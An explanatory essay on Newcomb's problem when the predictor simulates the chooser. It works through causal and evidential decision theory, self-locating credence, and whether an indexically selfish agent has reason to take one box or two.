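# Indexical selfishness and one-boxing when Newcomb's predictor simulates you

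## What is Newcomb's problem, and what changes if the predictor simulates you?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A very reliable predictor forecasts whether a person will take one box or two and fills the boxes accordingly. The person then chooses. Philosophers still disagree about the right choice because two decision rules that almost always agree recommend different choices here.

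Some newer arguments consider the possibility that the predictor runs a detailed simulation of the person. Someone standing in front of the boxes may then be that simulation. Some writers think this gives even someone who judges choices only by what they cause a reason to take one box. Whether it does depends partly on what the simulated person wants, and on what wanting money "for myself" means when there are two versions of the person.

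### The case for two boxes and the case for one

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, imagined a being in whose predictions you have enormous confidence. It has often predicted your choices, and those of many people like you, and so far as you know it has never been wrong about you. You now face a transparent box with $1,000 in it (K, for short) and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 (M) or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. If the being predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it put the million inside. If it predicted that you would take both, it left the opaque box empty. The prediction is over and done with, and you know all of this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* the payoffs look like this:

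| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two boxes goes column by column. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets you M + K instead of M. If it isn't, taking both gets you K instead of nothing. Either way you get $1,000 more, and nothing you do now can change which column you are in. An option that does better than another in every state *dominates* it, and the dominance principle is the rule that you should never choose a dominated option.

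The dominance rule is safe only when the act has no influence on which column of the table is the true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His reasoning has the form of a dominance argument, but it fails because studying makes passing more likely. Two-boxers think Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the prediction has already been made.

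The argument for taking one box is based instead on what you can infer about the prediction from each choice. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). Someone who takes one box then has a 99% chance of finding the million, which is worth $990,000 on average. Someone who takes both has a 1% chance of getting $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of getting $1,000, which is worth $11,000 on average.

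The predictor need not be nearly that accurate. If it is right with probability *q* whichever choice you make, taking one box pays *q*M on average and taking both pays (1 − *q*)M + K. Lewis (1979) worked out in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that one box pays more on average whenever *q* exceeds ½(1 + K/M). With these sums the threshold is 0.5005, so the two arguments conflict even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss.

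### Causal and evidential decision theory

Each argument is based on a general theory. On both theories, an agent should maximise expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average utility of an act's possible outcomes. The theories differ over which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses probabilities conditional on the act. Where *a* is an act, *s* ranges over the possible states of the world and *u* is utility,

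V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · *u*(*a*, *s*).

Learning that you took one box would make you nearly certain that the opaque box is full. In the example, P(full | one box) is 0.99 and P(full | two boxes) is 0.01, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. In the formulation that Lewis gave in 1981, the agent first lists the hypotheses *k* about how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now, and then weights each one by its plain, unconditional probability:

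U(*a*) = Σ P(*k*) · *u*(*a*, *k*).

Newcomb's problem needs only two such hypotheses, that the opaque box is full whatever the agent does and that it is empty whatever the agent does. If the agent gives the first a probability *p*, then one box is worth *p*M and two boxes are worth *p*M + K. The difference is K for every value of *p*, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes without settling how likely the million is. Yudkowsky and Soares express CDT as an operation on a causal diagram, which sets the act, recomputes whatever is downstream of it, and leaves everything else unchanged. (Their own proposal, functional decision theory, performs the operation on the output of the agent's decision procedure instead of on the physical act.) This version shows that CDT's verdict depends on the diagram being correct. If the opaque box's contents were downstream of the act, the calculation above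 would be wrong.

One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational person should still take the extra thousand. Neither side has persuaded the other. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the encyclopaedia article *Newcomb's problem*. Two-boxers also disagree about their reasons. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and defend two-boxing on other grounds.

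### A predictor who runs a copy

So far it has not mattered how the predictor makes the prediction. Lewis thought any process that could warrant a prediction would do, provided the agent's choice had no effect on it. He singled out simulation, in which the predictor makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the agent's predicament, and sees whether it takes its thousand. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. Lewis would take the thousand here too, because he would get his million or not regardless of what he did. But he wrote as the person outside the simulation. A sufficiently good replica would reason the same way, but its choice would make a difference, because the prediction depends on what the replica does.

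Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, argues that a predictor would have to simulate you, because you could base your choice on anything. Aaronson's character counts the letters in some childhood memories, gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. A predictor that can predict this can predict anything else about you, so it must in effect be running a copy of you. This seems right if the predictor has to handle every possible way of choosing, but it is less convincing if the predictor only needs an accuracy above 0.5005 on people who decide in the usual ways. It is therefore safer to treat the simulation as an assumption of one version of the problem than as a consequence of reliable prediction.

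That version runs as follows.

1. The predictor scans you, recording your memories, your habits of reasoning and whatever else bears on your choice.
2. The predictor runs the copy in a simulated room with two simulated boxes until it chooses, and then shuts the simulation down.
3. If the copy took only the opaque box, the predictor puts the million in the real opaque box. Otherwise the predictor leaves it empty.
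4. You walk into the real room and choose.
5. You keep whatever is in the box or boxes you took.

Here, an *instance* is one run of an agent, whether in a body or in a computer. This story has two instances: the simulated agent, who chooses at step 2, and the real agent, who chooses at step 4.

The simulated agent's choice determines whether the million is in the box, and the real agent's choice determines whether the thousand is added. Neither choice causes the other; they match because both agents start in the same state and choose under the same conditions. The numbers in the payoff table stay the same, but the column headings become "simulated agent takes one box" and "simulated agent takes two". If the copy is perfect, only two of the four outcomes are possible, $1,000,000 if both agents take one box and $1,000 if both take two.

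Step 2 stipulates that the simulation ends once the simulated agent has chosen, so that agent never collects anything. If the simulation continued and the agent could spend simulated money, it would have a stake of its own in the choice, and the problem would be a different one.

The predictor in this version can also be fallible. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes one that tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulated agent takes one box. On heads it fills the box or leaves it empty at random. It is always right on tails and right half the time on heads, so its overall accuracy is 75%. More generally, a predictor that simulates the agent with probability *σ* and otherwise acts at random is right with probability ½(1 + *σ*), so 99% accuracy requires simulating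 the agent 98% of the time. Lewis's threshold also becomes simpler, with EDT and CDT recommending different choices when *σ* exceeds K/M, or one in a thousand.

### Why the simulated agent must not know

The agent may know the whole timeline, but it must not be able to tell whether it is at step 2 or step 4.

Suppose the predictor carelessly simulates a room where the clock runs backwards. An agent who has heard about this can plan to take one box if the clock runs backwards and both if it runs forwards. The simulated agent sees the backwards clock and takes one box, so the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. The real agent sees a normal clock, takes both boxes, and leaves with $1,001,000. The simulation correctly predicted what the agent would do in a room with a backwards clock, but the predictor needed to know what the agent would do in a room with a normal one.

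An agent's choice can be treated as a function of its internal state and its observations. If the function is deterministic, a simulation that matches both will predict the choice perfectly. If the observations differ, the predictor has evaluated the function on the wrong input, and the prediction may be wrong. The simulation can still run on silicon, or on a different day from the real choice, as long as the agent can't detect the difference from either room. Even a visible difference is harmless if the agent would choose the same way regardless. But a predictor who has to be reliable about agents looking for an advantage must remove every clue. The agent can't create a clue either. Aaronson's character offers to prove that he is the real one by pinching himself, but a faithful copy would also pinch itself and feel the same thing.

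If the simulated agent cannot tell that it is simulated, the real agent cannot tell that it is real either. Cooper and colleagues build this into their formal model by requiring the agent to follow the same policy wherever it is in the problem. An agent in this position could know every fact about how the predictor, the simulation and the boxes are arranged and still not know which of the two instances it is.

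### Wanting the money for oneself

The payoff table lists amounts of money without saying who gets them. In the original problem it doesn't need to, because you know that you are the person with the real boxes, and so you know that "I get the money" and "the person with the real boxes gets the money" describe the same event. In the simulation version, the first statement is always false for the simulated agent, while the second may well be true. A description of the agent's preferences therefore has to specify which of the two it wants.

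An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, calls "I" essential because explanations of action cannot do without it. He recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to deal with the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". No other description of Perry explains what he did. Even "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if we add that he believed himself to be John Perry, which is a belief he would express using "I". Some philosophers doubt the claim, but Perry (2022) stands by it in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*

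Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extended the point to desire. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world, but not which of the two they are. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both want to live in exactly that world, which settles everything they want about how the world is, but neither much cares which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire, but it would not be a desire for any further fact about the world. Lewis called attitudes of this kind *de se*, about oneself, as opposed to *de dicto*, about how the world is.

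Decision theory needs very little change to accommodate indexical preferences. An ordinary utility function assigns a number to each possible world. Lewis's assigns one to each pair of a world and an inhabitant of it, called a "centred world", and probabilities attach to these pairs too. He used a case from Perry to show why the pairs are needed. Rudolf Lingens is an amnesiac lost in a library. He has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one at Stanford, where the way out is down, and one in the Widener library, where the way out is up. Each man may go up or down, which makes four possible worlds, and Lingens may be either man in each world, which makes eight cases. The world in which both men go down is good for Lingens if he is the man at Stanford and bad for him if he is the man in Widener, so no single number for that world can represent what he wants.

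The simulation version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the library case. The simulated agent takes one box or two, the real agent takes one box or two, and "I" may be either agent, which again gives eight cases across four worlds. But in the library each amnesiac's escape depends only on his own steps, whereas here the simulated agent's choice affects money that only the real agent can receive.

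The utility of being instance *i* in a world with history *h* is *u*(*h*, *i*). An agent's preferences are indexical if this utility can change with *i* while *h* stays fixed.

Even if the simulated agent is an exact copy of the original, the two can want different things. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, illustrates this with two nationalists from different countries who both live by "my country right or wrong". They state the same preference but can want opposite outcomes, because "my" refers to a different country for each of them. Armstrong applies this to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes up once or twice, depending on a coin toss, with her memory of any earlier waking erased. He remarks that it isn't obvious that the Monday Beauty would give up a chocolate so that the Tuesday Beauty could have three. He distinguishes selfish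 Beauties, who care about no other version of themselves, from altruistic ones, who count everyone's wellbeing, and from Beauties devoted to an impersonal cause, such as the number of paperclips in the world. Only the selfish ones disagree with their own copies about which outcomes are better.

Four such profiles matter for the simulation version. Let G be the amount the real agent takes home in a given history, and suppose utility is proportional to money.

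| What the agent cares about | Utility if it is the real agent | Utility if it is the simulated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its own instance only | G | 0 |
| All instances equally | G | G |
| The real agent only | G | G |
| Its own instance, plus weight *w* on others | G | *w*G |

All the disagreement is in the last column. The first row is *indexical selfishness*, where the agent cares about what happens to its own instance but not about copies. In the last row, *w* is the value the agent puts on a dollar for another instance, relative to a dollar for itself. At *w* = 0 the agent is selfish, as in the first row, and at *w* = 1 it cares equally about all instances. Any positive weight that the simulated agent gives to the real agent's winnings counts as *indexical altruism*.

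The second and third rows match only because the simulated agent has nothing to win or lose. If the simulation were painful, or if one choice kept it running longer, an agent who cared about all instances would take that into account, unlike one who cared only about the real instance.

Some contributions to the debate assume the third profile. The essay *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes that an agent who knew it was simulated would work for its real counterpart and not for itself, and acknowledges that this may be "a failure point of the theory". The worry is fair, because scanning a person who wants the money for herself produces a simulated agent who also wants it for herself, and "herself" now refers to the simulated agent. For the copy to have the third profile, the original must already have wanted the money to go to whoever faces the real boxes, whether or not that turned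 out to be her.

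## Why might a causal decision theorist take only one box?

Suppose the agent wants the money to go to whoever faces the real boxes, and knows how the predictor works. It can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. If it is simulated, its choice determines whether the million goes into the real box, whereas if it is real, its choice only determines whether to add the thousand. A causal decision theorist has to allow for both possibilities, and a thousand times as much money is at stake in the first. So unless the agent is almost certain that it is real, it should take one box.

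The dominance argument for taking both boxes doesn't rule out one-boxing here, because the simulated agent's choice affects what the predictor puts in the opaque box.

Several people have found this argument independently. Aaronson published it in November 2005 in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, asking readers to correct him if it was not new. Neal (2006) set it out the following August in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He mentions that he had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected, and that a blogger called "Count Iblis" had posted it in December 2005. Neal thinks the argument shows how thought experiments can mislead us when we grant a fantastic assumption but keep reasoning from premises that hold only in the ordinary world. Here we grant that a predictor can foresee nearly anyone's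 choice, but still assume that we are not inside the predictor's simulation.

### The sum for an agent who cares about the real agent's money

Let *s* be the agent's probability that it is the simulated agent. This is a *self-locating credence*, a probability about which instance one is rather than what the world is like. If the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, the agent has no way to tell which of the two instances it is, so *s* = ½ is the natural value. Suppose the agent is also 99% confident that both instances take one box.

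The first possibility is that the agent is simulated. If it takes one box, the predictor puts the million in the real opaque box. The real agent then gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box (99%) and $1,001,000 if it takes both (1%), for an average of $1,000,010. If the simulated agent takes both boxes, the predictor leaves the real opaque box empty, and the real agent gets nothing 99% of the time and $1,000 the other 1%, for an average of $10.

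If the agent is real, there is a 99% chance that the simulated agent took one box and the million is there. The expected value of taking one box is then $990,000, and that of taking both is $991,000.

| | If simulated | If real | Average at *s* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,010 | $990,000 | $995,005 |
| Take both boxes | $10 | $991,000 | $495,505 |

One box comes out ahead by $499,500. (An agent who cared only about its own instance would have zeros all the way down the first column, and the objection to the argument starts from there.)

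The 99% has no effect on this gap. In the first column it determines how likely the real agent is to add the thousand, which is worth $10 in both rows. In the second it determines how likely the million is to be there already, which is worth $990,000 in both rows. Write *c* for the probability that the other instance takes one box. Then

U(one box) = *s*[M + (1 − *c*)K] + (1 − *s*)*c*M

U(two boxes) = *s*(1 − *c*)K + (1 − *s*)(*c*M + K)

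and when we subtract the second line from the first, every term with *c* in it cancels:

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = *s*M − (1 − *s*)K.

At *s* = ½, taking one box is worth $500,000 − $500 = $499,500 more than taking both. An agent certain that the other instance would take both boxes would value one box at $500,500 and two at $1,000. In *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, the agent thinks the other instance is equally likely to take one box or both, so the values are $750,250 and $250,750. The difference is the same in both cases.

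This makes the advice to take one box stable. In some decision problems, a causal agent keeps changing its mind because whichever option it expects to choose, the other looks better. Here, an agent who expects to take both boxes still finds one box better, and an agent who expects to take one box has no reason to switch. Taking one box is therefore the only *ratifiable* policy, meaning the only one an agent has no reason to abandon when it expects to follow it.

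Taking one box is better whenever *s*M > (1 − *s*)K, or *s* > K/(M + K). With the usual sums, this threshold is 1/1001. An agent who cares about the real agent's money is therefore justified in taking both boxes only if it is at least 99.9% sure that it is real. It is hard to see how it could be that confident if the predictor has removed every clue.

The cancellation depends on a single simulation settling the prediction. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, also considers a predictor who runs several simulations because each is somewhat unreliable, and finds that a participant may do best to choose at random. The case of a predictor who runs three simulations and goes with the majority suggests why. One simulated agent's choice matters only if the other two disagree. If you are certain that every other instance takes one box, your own choice makes no difference if you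 are simulated, and taking one box costs you $1,000 if you are real, so you should take both. If you instead think that each of the others takes one box with an independent probability of 99%, the other two disagree about 2% of the time. Taking one box is then worth about $20,000 if you are simulated, far more than the $1,000 it costs if you are real. The expected gain and loss balance if you take one box about 99.98% of the time. But an agent who is certain that all the others take both boxes also has no reason to take only one, so with three simulations the best choice depends on what the agent expects its other instances to do.

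### Why this is not backward causation

An agent looking at a box that the predictor has apparently already filled seems to be choosing what is in it, which CDT is supposed to rule out. A commenter under *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* read the argument this way, taking it as an axiom of CDT that a choice cannot affect an earlier prediction. The commenter called the simulation of a decision "just one way of having backward-causality" and concluded that a theory that accepts the argument is no longer CDT.

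The poster replied by going through the order of events, calling the real agent A and the simulated agent B. The prediction comes after B's choice but before A's, so only B's choice can influence it. B hears that the prediction has already been made, but this is false. Neither agent knows whether it is A or B, so each thinks there is a 50% chance that its choice will influence the prediction in the ordinary way, forward in time.

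The commenter still worried that the real decision is "entangled" with an earlier observation, and that CDT can't take this into account. Neal, who had joined the discussion, answered that it doesn't need to, because the real and simulated agents can be treated as two different people making two decisions. The algebra supports him because *c* cancels, so an agent who believed the two choices were statistically independent would reach the same verdict by the same margin. The calculation even includes outcomes that a perfect copy makes impossible, such as the simulated agent taking one box and the real agent taking two. CDT allows them because it holds the other instance's choice fixed while comparing the agent's options.

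When the simulation is a perfect copy, an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking two. The difference of $999,000 is twice the causal agent's. The evidential agent gives full weight to both the effect on the prediction and the loss of the thousand left behind, since both go with its choice. The causal agent gives each half weight, because it can cause only one of them and doesn't know which. Cooper and colleagues use this feature to distinguish the simulation argument from theories on which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure, and so influences the prediction and the physical act together.

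The remaining uncertainty is about one's place in a sequence of events, and Neal thinks this kind of uncertainty is ordinary. You might know from family lore that you are descended from a famous person but not know whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. Such uncertainty can also affect decisions. Suppose you are wondering whether to post a letter supporting a friend's grant application, and you don't know if the committee has already met. Posting it wastes a stamp if the committee has met, but may get your friend the grant if it hasn't. A causal decision theorist who posts the letter isn't trying to change the past. Newcomb's problem is stranger only because the agent, not knowing the time, also doesn't know who it is.

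A causal decision theorist might also take one box for the simpler reason that they suspect a trick. One commenter on Aaronson's post suggested that the predictor may be a stage magician who changes the contents of the box after you choose. Someone who had watched a hundred correct predictions might well find that more likely than a brain simulation, and CDT would then recommend one box without relying on simulated copies. But this explanation rejects the stipulation that the predictor fills the box before the real agent chooses, whereas the simulation argument keeps it. Neal points out that Nozick also excluded time travel and the like, and says that anyone who sees a paradox here should suggest how such accurate predictions could be made without simulation or backward causation.

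### A predictor who simulates only on tails

So far the predictor has always run a simulation, but the 75% accurate predictor that Cooper and colleagues describe runs one only if a coin lands tails. Before the agent faces the problem, one-boxing looks clearly better, since it is worth $750,000 on average and two-boxing is worth $251,000. But an agent who is already in front of the boxes has to work out *s*, and there are two schools of thought about it.

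They come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, where Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. When she wakes, she doesn't know whether she has woken before. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

*Halfers* say the probability of heads is ½. Beauty gave heads that probability before she fell asleep, and she learns nothing about the coin by waking, since she knew she would wake up whatever happened. *Thirders* say the probability is ⅓, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, a third of all the wakings would follow heads, and she can't tell which kind of waking this is.

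Neal finds the case for a ⅓ probability of heads conclusive, and one of his arguments is about betting. Suppose Beauty may take a bet on every waking that pays her $2 if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads. If she gives heads a probability of ½, she expects to lose 50 cents on each bet and refuses. But a Beauty who always accepts loses $3 after heads and wins $4 after tails, because she bets twice, for an average gain of 50 cents per experiment. If she gives heads a probability of ⅓, she expects to gain 33 cents on each bet and accepts. The dispute continues, and a halfer can reply that the bet is attractive because it pays out twice on tails, which is a fact about the bets and not about the coin.

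The boxes have the same structure. On heads there is one instance, the real agent. On tails there are two, the real agent and the simulation, and halfers and thirders both divide the probability of tails equally between them. The probability of being the simulation, *s*, is therefore ¼ for a halfer, who gives tails ½, and ⅓ for a thirder, who gives tails ⅔. The expected gain from taking one box rather than two is still *s*M − (1 − *s*)K, because a real agent loses $1,000 by taking one box, whatever the predictor put in it.

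| | Probability of heads | *s* | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | ½ | ¼ | $249,250 |
| Thirding | ⅓ | ⅓ | $332,667 |

Under both rules, *s* is hundreds of times greater than 1/1001, so the agent takes one box without having to decide between them. Either rule also favors one box with much less accurate predictors. In *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem* (2017), Critch imagined one who predicts perfectly 10% of the time and at random otherwise. If the perfect predictions are simulations, *s* is 1/20 for halfers and 1/11 for thirders, and the expected gain from taking only one box is $49,050 for halfers and $90,000 for thirders.

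The choice of rule does matter when the predictor is hardly better than chance. If *σ* is again the probability that it runs a simulation, a thirder's *s* is *σ*/(1 + *σ*). The condition *s*M > (1 − *s*)K then becomes *σ* > K/M, or one in a thousand, which is also the threshold above which EDT favours one box. A halfer's *s* is *σ*/2, which gives *σ* > 2K/(M + K), or about two in a thousand. So if the predictor is right between 50.05% and 50.1% of the time, a halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes, even though one-boxing was the better policy to adopt beforehand. The thirder's choice matches the best policy, which is a case of a more general theorem by Piccione and Rubinstein.

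Halfers and thirders can also agree about a predictor that is right 75% of the time. Neal suggests that the errors might come from a careless assistant after an accurate simulation. Suppose the predictor always runs the simulation, but a quarter of the time the assistant does the opposite of what it indicates. There are then always two instances of the agent, so halfers and thirders both say that *s* = ½. By taking one box, the simulated agent raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%, which is worth $500,000. With *s* = ½, taking one box is ahead by $249,500 in expectation. A predictor's accuracy therefore doesn't settle how likely you are to be simulated, which also depends on where the errors arise.

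### Where the simulated agent's concern comes from

All these calculations count the real agent's winnings in full, even when the chooser is the simulated agent. The argument's proponents treated this premise in quite different ways.

Neal wrote in 2006 that you should take one box "supposing that the simulated 'you' has sympathy for the real 'you'", or supposing that you had always intended to give the money to a worthy charity. The charity case doesn't require anyone to care about copies, because both instances want the same charity to have the money, whichever of them hands it over.

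Neal also uses the argument against Nozick's thought experiment in which a friend can see into both boxes and would surely want you to take both. Neal replies that if you are simulated, the friend may not be there, and that if he is there and understands the situation, he will advise you to take one box. This reply works if the friend is as unsure as you are about whether the room is real. But a friend who knew he was in the real room would still tell you to take both.

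In 2026 Neal argues that CDT gives the right answer in every version of the problem. It recommends taking two boxes when the predictor is moderately accurate and uses statistics about categories of people, and one box when near-perfect prediction requires simulating a participant's thoughts. Two of his general conditions for a Newcomb problem are that a participant's utility depends only on the money obtained, and that participants have no motive to affect what another participant receives. If the simulated person counts as another participant, these conditions rule out the sympathy that the 2006 version relied on. The argument then works only if the real and simulated person count as one participant for this purpose, or if the conditions make an exception for them.

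Aaronson's post said that you lead a "double life inside the Predictor's head" and recommended taking one box, without stating the premise about what the simulated you wants. A few hours later, he told a reader in the comments that even in a simulated world your goal, "by assumption", is to maximise the expected earnings of the you in the real world. When a commenter on the later *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated you finds on opening the box, he replied that he had been implicitly assuming that the simulated you has no goals that differ from those of the real you. Knowing that you may be simulated should change your behaviour but not your goal, so it doesn't matter whether the simulated you finds a million dollars, finds nothing, or vanishes.

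Aaronson saw that this was awkward, because the lecture had also discussed a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga that seems to need the opposite assumption. In Elga's story, Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a perfect replica of him and will punish it unless it surrenders. Since he can't tell whether he is the replica, he has a reason to surrender. But the threat works only if he would care about his own suffering if he were the replica. If the replica cared only about the original Dr. Evil's success, it would refuse to surrender and accept the punishment. Aaronson conceded that one can't accept both solutions without finding some essential difference between the two problems.

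The difference he suggested was that Newcomb's problem doesn't specify what the simulated you wants. It might get the same reward as the real you, get the opposite one, or have no aims of its own, so one could argue for using the only utility the problem does specify, which is the real you's. This seems too quick. Uncertainty about the simulated agent's rewards may well cancel out, but then an agent who wants money for itself has nothing at stake if it is the simulation, and the cancellation doesn't give it a stake in the real agent's reward.

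By the time of *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson had put the premise into the argument itself, describing two entities, separated in space and time, that are "tethered together" and share common interests. They are tethered because a good enough simulation makes the same choice as the original. That they share interests is a further assumption, since two people who always act alike may still each want the money for themselves.

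*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, written without knowledge of the earlier versions of the argument, offers a modest defence of the premise. If you were designing an agent, you would at least want it to care about its real counterpart. The post also applies the argument to *counterfactual mugging*, in which the predictor tosses a coin and, on tails, asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $1,000,000 if it predicts that you would have paid. If it simulates you only on heads, then someone who hears the request has a ½ chance of being simulated, on heads, and a ½ chance of being real, on tails. Paying gains the real agent $1,000,000 in the first case and loses $100 in the second, so CDT recommends paying, with an expected gain of $499,950. This recommendation again depends on the simulated agent caring about money that it will never see.

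Critch takes the argument furthest by applying it to transparent boxes. Even when you can see whether the million is there, he recommends taking one box, because what you see might be part of a simulation that the predictor ran yesterday. His argument also doesn't require the simulation to be conscious. Suppose you intend to take both boxes if you notice that you are conscious, and one box otherwise. If the predictor is reliably right about you, its simulation must also follow the "conscious" branch of your plan, so the part of you that makes the decision can't use your consciousness to establish that you are real. Neal, by contrast, relies on a functionalist view of the mind, on which a sufficiently accurate simulation would be conscious.

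Critch says that you should clearly take one box if you care how much money the real you gets, and he is the only one of these writers to argue that you ought to care. His reason is that "people whose copies care about each other perform better than people who don't". That may be a good reason to want to be such a person before anyone scans you, but it is not obviously a reason for a simulated agent who doesn't already care to start caring, because the extra money goes to someone else.

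## What does a causal agent that cares only about its own instance choose?

A causal agent that cares only about its own instance takes both boxes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, raised this objection to the simulation argument in the 2021 essay *Can you control the past?* Some people hope to save CDT by appealing to uncertainty about who you are, and the first of Carlsmith's four replies is that this doesn't work if you are indexically selfish.

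Suppose the real agent and the simulated agent each care only about themselves. The predictor will end the simulation as soon as the simulated agent chooses, so that agent gains nothing from either choice and is indifferent between them. The real agent, as a causal decision theorist, prefers to take both boxes for the extra $1,000. You don't know which agent you are, but taking both boxes is better for you if you are real and no worse if you are simulated, so you take both.

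Carlsmith considers an agent who thinks it has a 50% chance of being simulated and is 99% confident that both instances will take both boxes. If it is simulated, it gets nothing whatever it chooses. If it is real, there is a 1% chance that the million is there, so the expected payoff is $10,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Averaged over the two cases, the expected payoff is $5,000 for one box and $5,500 for both.

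The earlier calculation was for an agent who wanted the real agent to have the money and was 99% confident that both instances would take one box. If the agent is selfish but has the same beliefs, the value of taking both boxes falls only slightly, from $495,505 to $495,500, while the value of taking one box falls from $995,005 to $495,000. Taking one box was worth more only because a simulated agent could secure the million for the real agent. A selfish agent doesn't value that, so taking both boxes is worth $500 more to it.

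### Why the agent's beliefs make no difference

Carlsmith adds that the result doesn't depend on what you expect the two instances to do, or on how likely you think you are to be the simulation. The essay gives no proof, but there is a short one. As before, *s* is the probability that you are simulated and *c* is the probability that the other instance takes one box. Then

U(one box) = *s* · 0 + (1 − *s*)*c*M

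U(two boxes) = *s* · 0 + (1 − *s*)(*c*M + K)

and so

U(two boxes) − U(one box) = (1 − *s*)K.

The term with *c* cancels, and (1 − *s*)K is positive whenever *s* is below 1. If *s* is 1 the options tie, so Carlsmith's claim has one exception. But an agent who can't tell the two rooms apart has no reason to be certain that it is in the simulated one.

The same conclusion follows without any probabilities, from a table of what you yourself would receive.

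| Your situation | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You are simulated | $0 | $0 |
| You are real and the million is there | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You are real and the million is not there | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in two of the three rows and no worse in the other, and your choice doesn't affect which row you are in. If you are real, the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. If you are simulated, your choice determines what goes into the real box, but you stay in the top row either way. A selfish agent can therefore accept that it may influence the prediction and still gain nothing from that influence.

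The predictor's method matters much less to this agent than to one who cares about the real agent's money. If the predictor simulates only on tails, *s* is ¼ for halfers and ⅓ for thirders, so taking both boxes is better by $750 or $667 respectively. If it runs three simulations and goes with the majority, *s* is ¾ and taking both is better by $250. An agent who cares about the real agent's winnings may want to randomise in that case, but a selfish one has no reason to. With *N* simulations and one real agent, all equally likely to be you, the advantage of taking both boxes is K/(*N* + 1), which shrinks as *N* grows but never reverses. It is $1 when *N* is 999.

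Selfishness also reverses the agent's choice in counterfactual mugging. An agent that hears the request for $100 and cares about its real counterpart expects to gain $499,950 by paying. A selfish agent gains nothing by paying if it is simulated and loses $100 if it is real, so it expects to lose $50 and refuses.

If the simulation is accurate, a selfish causal agent in front of the boxes will find the opaque one empty and leave with $1,000, and it may know this in advance. If it is real, it would like the simulated agent to have taken one box, and taking one box itself would be excellent evidence that the simulated agent did. Carlsmith considers an agent who tries to "acausally induce" the other instance to cooperate in this way, and replies that CDT is supposed to reject such reasoning. Under the simulation argument, a causal decision theorist can take one box without such reasoning, but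 only if the simulated agent cares about someone else.

### How much concern would change the choice?

Carlsmith compares an agent who cares only about the real agent with one who cares only about itself. Most people would probably fall somewhere in between, and the same algebra shows how much concern the simulation argument needs. Let *w* again be the weight you give to another instance's money. If you are simulated, taking one box gets the real agent an extra million, which is worth *w*M to you. If you are real, it costs you K. One box is therefore better when

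*sw*M > (1 − *s*)K, or *w* > (1 − *s*)K/(*s*M).

At *s* = ½ the threshold is 0.001, so an agent takes one box if it would give up more than a tenth of a cent to get another instance a dollar. Only the simulated agent's concern for the real agent matters, because the real agent can't do anything for a simulation that has already ended.

The required concern rises as being simulated becomes less likely. For the predictor that simulates only on tails, it is 0.002 for thirders and 0.003 for halfers. For Critch's predictor, which is perfect 10% of the time and random otherwise, the required concern is 0.010 for thirders and 0.019 for halfers, which means valuing another instance's dollar at between one and two cents. It reaches 1 when *s* is 1/1001, where an agent who values another instance's money as much as its own is indifferent between one box and two.

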